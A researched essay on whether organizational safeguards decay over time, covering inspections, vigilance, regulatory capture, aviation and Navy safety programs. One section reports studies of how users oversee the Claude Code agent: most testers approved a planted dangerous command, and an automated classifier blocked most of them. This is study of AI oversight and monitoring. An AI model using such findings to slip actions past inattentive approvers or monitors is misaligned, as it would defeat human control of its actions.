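Marais and Leveson's complacency loop produces the same kind of cycle. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned the findings on drug companies into a simulation, in which a company's delay in responding to an error strongly affects later cycles. But the simulated companies forget because the equations make attention decline when there are no errors, and the paper adds no new data that could test this assumption.

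Polidoro goes further and argues that companies cannot give safety and other goals equal attention, because none in the sample was observed doing so. That may be true of drug companies in those years. But safety might need far less than half of an organization's attention, so an organization that pursues other goals doesn't necessarily neglect safety.

### Learning from failed launches

An organization's safety can improve with age if it learns from failure. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches, where failures are common and hard to conceal, to test whether organizations do learn. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later.

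Madsen and Desai also estimated that organizations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures a year later, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone after about six years, and half the knowledge from a success after about eight months. The figure for success is shaky. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), the researchers say they found little significant learning from success in the first place, so they had little knowledge loss to measure.

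A more serious objection concerns the method. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) examined the usual way of studying this question, which relates an organization's chance of failure to its running totals of past successes and failures. They list the launch study among those that used this method.

A statistical model can make an organization appear to have learned from failure when nobody learned anything and its rockets fail purely at random. Before each failure, the number of past successes climbs with every launch, and the failure comes when that number is at its highest. Within each stretch, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. To fit the whole record, the model must then estimate that each past failure lowers the risk again, which looks like learning.

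Bennett and Snyder tested the usual method for detecting learning from failure on 1,000 sets of random outcomes with a 1% chance of failure. It produced statistically significant effects in about half the sets, when it should have done so in about 5%. They then applied the method to American liver transplants. It showed strong learning from patients' deaths in the real records, but the effect was twice as large when a computer assigned the deaths at random.

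They also tried a method that looks only at the outcomes of recent operations and doesn't have this flaw. Across about 111,600 transplants, when a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient's risk was *higher* by 0.74 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.18%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

This doesn't prove that surgeons fail to learn. A hospital may need months to change a procedure, and many transplant patients die from causes that no change in procedure would have prevented. Bennett and Snyder also accept that individual studies differ from the standard model in ways that may reduce the problem. The 89% figure is weak evidence until someone reanalyzes the launch data with a method that passes the random-data test.

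### Near misses

Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle Atlantis had a large foam strike, which NASA left as an "action item." After Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business. Desai attributes the difference to NASA having counted the Atlantis flight as a success.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people generally evaluate a near miss as a success and so feel safer after it. In one of their experiments, described in the paper's *Electronic Companion*, two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. Comparing the groups therefore separates how safe people feel from how high they calculate the risk to be.

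The near-miss information made people more willing to take risks. Heinrich, Seifert and Then connect this result to 1978 field data on floods, in which people who had escaped damage by luck were more willing to let their insurance lapse.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. In Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and were more inclined to take precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Managers can therefore influence how staff respond to a near miss by how they describe it.

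These experiments are good evidence for one step in the theories of drift, because the researchers controlled what people knew. But the experiments tested individuals making a few decisions and did not follow any organization over time. An airline with a reporting system and a regulator may correct mistakes that one person would repeat.

### How fast does knowledge fade?

Economists have measured forgetting most precisely in production. A factory usually needs fewer hours to make each unit as it gains experience. If it later needs more hours than expected for its level of experience, it may have lost some of its knowledge.

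The best-known case is the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote and colleagues estimated that the yards kept about 75% of their knowledge from one month to the next, which would leave only 3% after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives, found much less forgetting, and concluded that the true rate of forgetting "may well be zero".

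Part of the difficulty is that yards sometimes switched to an unfamiliar kind of ship, which takes more hours to build for a while even if the workers have forgotten nothing. Thompson's data made it possible to adjust for these switches.

Lanier Benkard estimated the loss at about 4% a month in his 2000 study of the Lockheed TriStar airliner. The table shows what each estimate implies if its rate stays constant.

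| Knowledge | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 3% | Almost none |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | Possibly all | Possibly all |
| TriStar airliner | 61% | 9% |
| Rocket launches, lessons from failure | 89% | 56% |
| Rocket launches, lessons from success | 34% | 0.5% |

Estimates from two analyses of the same shipyards range from almost total loss to none, so researchers cannot apply one industry's loss rate to another.

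Organizations that forget may still keep most of what they gained. *Does organizational forgetting affect vendor quality performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16% of the suppliers' gains from experience and 13% of their gains from deliberate efforts, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

Organizations can retain knowledge partly because they don't have to store it all in people's heads. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a car assembly plant where defects per car halved with every tenfold increase in the number of cars built. They concluded that the workers themselves did not retain most of what the plant had learned. When the plant added a second shift, the new shift started with fewer defects per car than the first shift had (NBER, *Learning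 by Doing*). High staff turnover need not destroy a plant's knowledge if the plant has built it into equipment and procedures.

Safeguards may be easier to forget than production skills. Workers at a car plant find defects every day and can correct them at once. The crew of a chemical plant may go for years without using an emergency procedure, and they will not learn from their daily work that they have forgotten it.

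### Do hospital improvements last?

Researchers sometimes return to hospital projects for preventing infections and other harm to see how much of them remains, and the results are mixed. In *Sustaining Quality Improvement to Increase Adverse Childhood Experience Questionnaire Response Rates*, Commaroto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which only 45% of projects kept delivering parts of their program and 33% did not last a year after completion, which means about two-thirds did.

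A network of children's heart units ran an 18-month project to prevent cardiac arrests. The arrest rate, adjusted for patients' risk, fell by 30% at 15 hospitals. *Sustained Performance of Cardiac Arrest Prevention in Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care Units* then followed 17 hospitals for two more years. It compared 13,082 admissions during the project with 16,284 afterwards and found no difference in the adjusted rate.

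Patients had higher odds of a cardiac arrest in hospitals whose engagement in the work had waned, as the renewal form of the conditional claim predicts. But hospitals were not assigned their levels of engagement, so a shortage of nurses, for example, could have both reduced engagement and harmed patients.

Some improvements have lasted longer. *Implementing strategies to prevent infections in acute-care settings* describes a study in which intensive care units kept bloodstream infections down for a decade. The researchers did not measure whether staff were still following the original procedures, so better equipment or another change may have helped. At another hospital, staff were still using urinary catheters appropriately eight years after a prevention program began.

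David Chambers, Russell Glasgow and Kurt Stange argue in *The dynamic sustainability framework* (2013) that researchers too readily expect programs to fade. They question two common assumptions. The first, "voltage drop", is that a program will do less good as it moves from controlled trials into everyday use and then continues over time. The second, "program drift", is that any departure from the written instructions will reduce the benefit. Chambers and his colleagues think hospitals should keep adapting a program as patients, staff and treatments change.

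By their argument, a study that measures decay as falling adherence can mistake an improvement for decay. If nurses replace an awkward step with a better one, adherence falls while safety improves. Researchers can avoid this mistake by also measuring patient outcomes. But somebody still has to check that each adaptation works, because permission to adapt also gives people an excuse to drop whatever is inconvenient. The mechanics and managers in Dekker's and Vaughan's cases did this one reasonable step at a time.

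A mental health program in Lagos, Nigeria, shows why some adaptation may be unavoidable. It had trained more than 800 non-specialist health workers, but about 30% of providers left each year. If workers left at random and nobody trained replacements, about 17% of the original group would remain after five years. *Exploring contextual barriers and facilitators to sustaining mental health integration* argues that some deviations from the program's protocol helped keep it going.

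The most direct test of the renewal claim would be to stop the renewal and see whether safety declines. *Assessing the sustainability of compliance with surgical site infection prophylaxis* describes a plan for such a study, which would examine whether hospitals keep up their precautions against surgical infections after mandatory reporting on them ends.

### How the findings bear on the three claims

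Of these studies, the drug-plant study most strongly supports the claim that safeguards decline unless people work to renew them. None of the studies supports the claim that decline is inevitable. The stable cardiac arrest rates are evidence against it, though two years is too short to settle the question.

The studies are a much weaker test of the conditional claim that safety decays under pressure. Manning wanted to know whether generic drug makers, which face thin margins and strong price competition, decay faster than other companies, but the 2012 study could not answer that. The drug-company cycle fits the idea that other goals compete with safety, but the researchers inferred that competition from patents and drug tests rather than budgets.

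| Setting | Measure | Direction | Rate | What reversed or limited decline | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug plants, Anand and colleagues | Inspection results | Decline between inspections | Depends on the logarithm of time | Inspections and acquisitions | Conditional, renewal form |
| Drug plants in the pandemic, Eglovitch | Official-action grades | Worse | Share doubled in two years, partly through selection | Not tested | Conditional, renewal form, weakly |
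| Drug companies, Haunschild and colleagues | Patents, drug tests and trial articles | Cycle | No fixed period | Serious errors | Conditional, mainly renewal form |
| Rocket launches, Madsen and Desai | Failed launches | Improvement after failures | 11% of lessons from failure lost per year | New failures | Conditional, renewal form, if the method is sound |
| Near-miss experiments, Dillon and Tinsley | Individual decisions | More risk-taking | Not measured over time | Seeing the event as an almost-disaster | Occasional |
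| Wartime shipyards, Thompson | Production efficiency | Little or no loss | Possibly zero | Not applicable | None |
| Car-parts suppliers, *Does organizational forgetting affect vendor quality performance?* | Quality gains | Partial loss | 13–16% of gains affected | Deliberate efforts lost slightly less | Occasional |
| Car assembly plant, Levitt and colleagues | Defects per car | Improvement | Halved with each tenfold rise in output | Knowledge built into the plant's systems | None; counts against a general law of decline |
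| Children's heart units, *Sustained Performance of Cardiac Arrest Prevention* | Cardiac arrests | Stable on average | No detectable change over two years | Continued engagement | Conditional, renewal form |

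## Do inspectors and supervisors become less watchful?

Inspections seem to have halted the decline at drug plants, but they can keep doing so only if inspectors still notice problems. An inspector's attention might fade over an afternoon, or over several visits to the same plant. A whole agency might become less watchful over decades.

### When the same inspector returns

George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah studied repeat visits in the medical device industry. They matched 4,767 FDA inspections with 2,863 product recalls from 2,244 plants, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). In their paper, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, they found that grades stopped being a reliable guide to recalls when the same investigator kept returning. They also found that the recall hazard rose with these repeat visits,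 whatever grade the plant received. Compared with an investigator's first visit, it was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third.

Repeat visits could be linked to recalls even if every investigator stayed equally alert, because the FDA may send investigators back to plants it already worries about. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* has several checks on this. A plant's previous grade did not predict whether it would get a familiar investigator, although plants making devices that need the FDA's strictest form of approval were more likely to get one. The recall hazard also rose with repeat visits when the analysis was limited to routine inspections, which the FDA doesn't carry out in response to a known problem.

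The most telling check compares consecutive visits with interrupted ones. When the same investigator carried out consecutive inspections, the recall hazard rose by about 22% per visit. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the returning investigator's visit was associated with a hazard about 40% lower. If troubled plants explained the whole pattern, a colleague's visit should not reverse it. Knowing a plant well may even help an investigator if someone else sometimes inspects it too. But only 423 of the inspections were interrupted returns, and only 171 were third visits, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction.

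The study can't show whether the investigators or the plants changed. Siemsen suggests that familiarity lets a plant relax its standards. But if plants were getting worse, equally alert investigators should have given the worst grade more often on later visits, and they were about as likely to give it then as on the first visit.

INFORMS reports the researchers' estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for an extra $800,000 in travel. That is $8,000 per recall prevented, which is cheap if familiarity causes the extra recalls.

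Restaurant inspections show more clearly how quickly attention falls. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) analyzes 426,831 inspections of Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, about 27% more than returning inspectors did. The number jumped again when the next new inspector arrived, so restaurants probably hadn't fixed many of the problems that returning inspectors didn't report.

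Inspectors also differ in what they care about. If one is strict about bathrooms and lenient about food temperature, the restaurant has a reason to clean its bathrooms and neglect its refrigerator. After allowing for such differences, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than an inspector returning for a second visit. They attribute this mainly to the new inspector's closer attention.

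The researchers considered bribery and favoritism unlikely. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate branch of the agency set the amount, and a restaurant willing to bribe an inspector had reason to do so on the first visit. To check whether the agency was sending new inspectors to dirty restaurants, they looked at changes of inspector caused by retirements and arrivals in the area, which no single restaurant could influence, and found that the gap remained.

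Almost all of the decline came between the first and second visits. Inspectors reported 0.29 fewer critical violations on their second visit than on their first, but only 0.013 fewer on their third than on their second. This is a one-time loss of attention rather than a continuous decline, and the agency can undo it by sending a different inspector.

Some of the decline in inspectors' watchfulness is gone by the next day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations after they had spent more of the day inspecting, and when an inspection risked making them finish late. They cited more after visiting a place that had done badly. The study estimated that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the daily schedule had no effect and a bad previous visit had twice the effect.

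### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. This fall in detection during a long watch is called the vigilance decrement. It was steepest early on, and alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented it.

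People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People decide more quickly that a target isn't there when they rarely find one.

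Because of this prevalence effect, if a company fixes most of its faults, its inspectors will find fewer and may become worse at spotting those that remain. That doesn't necessarily make the company less safe, because the inspectors may still miss fewer faults in total. Among 1,000 images, the volunteers would have missed about 35 of 500 tools in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. They would have missed a share four times as high in the second case, but less than a tenth as many tools.

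The more serious danger is that a new kind of fault appears after inspectors have found almost nothing for years. One remedy is to show inspectors targets more often. Airport X-ray systems insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, then notify the screener that it was a test. This gives screeners practice and measures how many threats they miss, which can't be inferred from a long period without an attack.

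### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents now monitor them in a similar way. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Its original default setting required the user to approve each action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. To find out whether people were reading them, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know the study was measuring this, and approving the command did no harm.

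Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. About 17% rejected it when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This resembles Mackworth's decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers were also not doing their own work, and people might be more careful with files they care about.

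Approval was a weak safeguard for most testers even before it had time to decay, since about 83% of them approved a dangerous command near the beginning. Fatigue may explain the later fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain those early approvals.

Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. When Claude presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time. A plan gives them something to judge, and rejecting one is a normal part of the job, whereas a permission request usually interrupts them to get approval for a routine command. The design of the request may therefore matter as much as the user's diligence.

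The same study tested auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its performance did not change with session length. These testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so using both checks would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since auto mode lets people use its product for longer without interruption. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

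An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that as users gained experience over weeks and months, they increasingly let Claude Code run without approving its actions, but also stopped it more often while it was working.

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs without manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
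| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

If people were just paying less attention, both approvals and interruptions should fall. Anthropic interprets the data as a change of strategy, from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The testers' results make this change seem sensible, because clicking "approve" rarely worked as a check.

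But more interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection, because a person can be good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood a task and still miss a command that deletes a database. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had the help they needed.

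Experienced users may also have been different from the beginning. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that such users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that software is unusually easy to test, so people may find it harder to supervise agents this way in other fields. To settle whether supervision improves with experience, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in the same users' work at 10, 100 and 750 sessions and count how many the users stop by any method.

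### Do regulatory agencies age?

A tired inspector is easier to replace than a regulatory agency whose outlook has changed. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory agencies have a life cycle. An agency begins with public support and a sense of mission, but the public loses interest while the industry keeps watching. The agency becomes cautious and rigid, and in old age it mainly protects the businesses it regulates.

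The idea is older than Bernstein's book. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that as the commission aged, it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) notes that scholars have repeatedly quoted this letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. But the letter shows only what one interested observer expected.

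The economist George Stigler gave a different explanation in 1971. In his theory, an industry obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, for instance by keeping out new competitors. A regulator designed this way serves the industry from the start, so it has no earlier independence to lose. Unlike Bernstein's theory, Stigler's gives no reason to expect old agencies to be more captured than young ones.

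Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, tested Bernstein's prediction on eight agencies over their entire lifetimes. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose political support, and they did not become more captured or more rigid. This is enough to refute the claim that aging always harms a regulator, though eight agencies are too few to show that it never does. Weingast (1978) examined how Congress funded several agencies and tentatively rejected both the life cycle theory and the theory that agencies are cartels by design, because groups other than producers also had influence.

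The life cycle might still occur under some conditions. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) presents a mathematical model in which capture grows out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group, and the rules governing the agency limit the group's influence. These dealings resemble, on a larger scale, the familiarity between investigators and device plants. The model shows that capture can develop this way but doesn't estimate how often it does.

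Capture itself is hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss define it as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They want anyone alleging capture to do three things:

- State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
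- Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Many allegations of regulatory capture rest only on the fact that an industry benefited. For example, large textile companies stopped seeking changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they had complied with it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they wanted to keep the standard because it raised competitors' costs of entering the market. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could equally have survived because of inertia or broad public support. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so showing that an industry benefited is not enough to show capture.

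Their strict test will miss some real cases, as they acknowledge, because companies rarely write down an intention to weaken regulation. The test also fits poorly with what Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call cultural capture, in which regulators sincerely come to see the world as the industry does. Nobody has to bribe or threaten these regulators, and they may believe they are serving the public as well as ever.

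The degree of capture matters too. Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million. If industry influence weakens it so that it prevents only $70 million of harm at the same cost, the public still gains $30 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new one. They think that most regulators, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, but found little credible evidence of strong capture. If they are right, regulators can lose some effectiveness without becoming useless.

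### The 737 MAX: decay or policy?

The US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of these ideas. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety checking on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In an internal Boeing survey that year, which congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

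Much of this apparent decline in watchfulness was a deliberate change, made openly, rather than a build-up of unnoticed shortcuts. The FAA had used company engineers to check designs for decades. Under the older system, it appointed them individually. In 2005 it adopted a rule that let an approved company select and manage them itself, and Boeing began working under that system in 2009. The FAA argued that it could then concentrate its own limited staff on the riskiest questions.

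Something closer to drift happened within the project. During testing in 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at one time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA staff did not learn how much more powerful MCAS had become. An official who had judged the original version a minor change would have had little reason to look again.

Delegation may not fully explain that gap. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A regulator that delegated nothing could still have approved the aircraft if it had received the wrong information.

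The evidence for capture is also mixed. Boeing lobbied for a law that pushed the FAA to delegate even more, and it passed weeks before the first crash. The lobbying shows intent and action by the industry, which Carpenter and Moss require for capture. But the FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, so the 2018 law cannot have caused the failure. Proving capture would require evidence that industry influence produced the earlier rules or the decisions about this aircraft, and that the FAA would otherwise have acted differently.

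A deliberate policy can still weaken a safeguard over time, so the 737 MAX may be a case of decay even if most of it was not drift. To establish that, someone would have to compare the errors missed under the old and new systems across many aircraft. The distinction between policy and drift also affects the remedy, because rotating FAA inspectors would not have changed who had the authority to check the design. Congress changed part of that in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve each engineer a company selects to check designs.

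## Which safeguards have held for decades, and why?

The FAA made its mistakes over the 737 MAX during a long decline in the risk of flying. Several industries and organizations appear to have stayed safe, or become safer, over half a century, which should not happen if safety decays everywhere. Their routines may help explain what prevents decay.

### Flying has become much safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the chance that someone who boards a commercial flight anywhere in the world will die in an accident or attack. MIT News' *Study* gives their results:

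| Period | Deaths per billion boardings (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 2,900 |
| 1978–1987 | 1,300 |
| 1988–1997 | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 130 |
| 2018–2022 | 73 |

Passengers' risk of death fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. Passengers in the countries with the worst records were still 36.5 times as likely to die as those in the safest group, but their risk had also roughly halved.

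The latest death rate is above this trend. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025, up from 65 in 2024. A steady 7% decline would have brought the rate down to about 50. But the crash of Air India flight 171 caused 260 of the year's 387 deaths, and without it the rate would have been about 26. The data company Cirium also found that 2025 had the worst passenger death rate since 2018, according to 256 Business News' *How a single Air India crash skewed 2025 aviation fatality figures*.

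Counting fatal accidents instead of deaths makes the figures less dependent on how many people were on one aircraft. The airlines' trade association reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016 (IATA (2026)). The fatal accident rate fell by about 5% a year between the two periods.

Figures from different sources can't be compared directly, because the definitions differ. For 2025, ICAO counted 4 fatal accidents and IATA counted 8, while Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 12. Even within one source, the kinds of accidents counted can change over time. IATA includes any accident that causes more than $1 million of damage, and it has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005. Milder accidents now qualify, so the real improvement is larger than the count suggests.

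The long decline in the risk of flying shows that not every industry becomes more dangerous with time, but it doesn't show that every safeguard in aviation has held. Barnett attributes the decline to better technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, along with training and the work of regulators and investigators. New equipment could have made flying safer overall even while some older precautions got worse.

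### Do very safe systems stop improving?

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, argued in 2001 that almost totally safe systems reach a limit. Adding rules, training and automatic protection makes a dangerous system safer. But in a system that is already very safe, he thought, each addition also brings complexity, and the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of ordinary actions. Reports of minor incidents then stop being useful as warnings. Dekker similarly argues that adding procedures can distract people from the work those procedures are meant to protect.

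Amalberti put the limit of safety at about one disastrous accident per two million units of activity and wrote that no system had done better. Airlines now have, if a flight counts as one unit. IATA's latest five-year rate is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, and not every fatal accident is a disaster.

That shows the number is wrong, but a limit may still exist at some lower level. Amalberti's point about complexity also still holds, since a new safeguard can do harm at any level of risk. The prediction about incident reports is easier to test, and a collision in 2025 counts against it.

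### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one of the runways. If a helicopter flew over the eastern shore at the recommended maximum of 200 feet, a landing airplane would pass about 75 feet above it. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

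There had been many warnings of the hazard. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month, or more than 15,000 times in total. Most of these encounters were probably harmless, but helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 also came within 500 feet of an airplane five to six times a month. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters in less than five years.

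After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, but the FAA did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its chart specifications reserved the term for hazards on the ground.

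Several checks meant to catch such a problem had lapsed or did not work. FAA managers had to review helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce records of any such review for the Washington chart. An automated system flagged 874 events in the area for review between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls throughout that period.

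One change inside the tower looks like drift. A supervisor could assign one controller to handle both airplanes and helicopters, which increased that controller's workload. Until 2023, the supervisor had to log the time and reason for doing this. The tower then dropped the requirement, which the NTSB thinks probably made combining the jobs seem normal. On the night of the accident, one controller was doing both jobs although there were enough staff to split them. The NTSB also found that a "make it work" attitude had become routine as controllers handled more traffic with less space between arrivals.

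The route itself, however, was a design hazard that the FAA left in place. Nobody had gradually moved it closer to the runway, and the published figures are averages that cannot show whether close encounters were becoming more common. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its probable cause with where the FAA had put the route, and it also lists traffic growth that "degraded safety over time" among the contributing factors.

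A worldwide improvement can hide a local decline. Suppose 100 airports each have the same risk. If 99 of them halve it while the last becomes ten times as dangerous, the total risk still falls by about 40%. National and global accident rates are therefore poor evidence about any particular control tower, even though they are good evidence about the industry as a whole.

The FAA closed the dangerous section of the route within two months of the accident but has been slower to make wider changes. By September 2026, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan 2026, *NTSB*). One of the 11 concerned a requirement for aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic.

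### Submarines that have to stay certified

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing 129 people. It had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to seawater pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only where testing would not delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, so the submarine may have had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, that the reactor shut down, and that ice then blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks.

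Within two months of losing the USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program intended only to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), presented to Congress, reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. The Navy has since lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certification. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the program, still gives the same totals.

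The comparison is less clear than it looks because many of the 16 losses involved primitive boats from before 1945. The Navy historian Cox (2018) points out in *H-019-3* that the total also depends on what counts as a loss. SUBSAFE's count excludes the Guitarro, which sank beside a pier in 1969 while still under construction, and the Miami, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012.

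A fairer baseline is the period from 1946 to 1962, when the Navy lost two submarines in 17 years, the Cochino and the Stickleback. It lost one in the 62 years from 1964 to 2025. If the risk had never changed, there would be about a 12% chance of at least two of those three losses falling in the earlier period. Including the Thresher lowers the chance to 4%, but this favors SUBSAFE, because the Navy started the program in response to that loss. The risk probably did fall, but the number of sinkings alone is not overwhelming evidence that SUBSAFE was the cause.

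In 1984, 21 years into the program, the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation, and in 1985 it created an independent office to audit compliance. After the auditors found discrepancies, a group of senior engineers reviewed the work at submarine facilities. The engineers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and saw that people had begun to treat binding standards as goals.

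SUBSAFE decayed, but the Navy noticed because it was checking the work, and it tightened the program before losing a certified submarine. This is good evidence that organizational safety decays unless people renew it, and it suggests that a long period of success can make renewal more necessary.

The audits can still miss a great deal. SUBSAFE relies on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning signed records of each weld, test and part. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines from 1985 until 2017, when a colleague noticed altered records. The paperwork had looked sound even though some of the steel was weaker than it should have been. The Navy's large safety margins may have done as much as its checks to keep the submarines safe.

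### The Navy's reactors

A separate organization, Naval Reactors, has controlled the design, operation and maintenance of the U.S. Navy's nuclear power plants since the late 1940s. The Navy's reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without what the Navy defines as a reactor accident.

The organization is as old as the reactors, so there is no earlier period to compare its record with. The Soviet Navy, a rough comparison, had several serious reactor accidents, including those on the submarines K-19 in 1961, K-27 in 1968 and K-431 in 1985. Soviet reactors had different designs, so better management cannot fully explain the American record, but the accidents show that reactors at sea are not automatically safe.

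Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded Naval Reactors, ran it for more than three decades. An organization that depends on one forceful person might weaken when that person leaves. In 1982, the year Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an order that gave later directors eight-year terms, much longer than most military postings, and made them answerable to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Congress later put the arrangement into law. The director also has representatives at shipyards and laboratories who report to headquarters, so they can raise problems without going through the managers responsible for the schedule.

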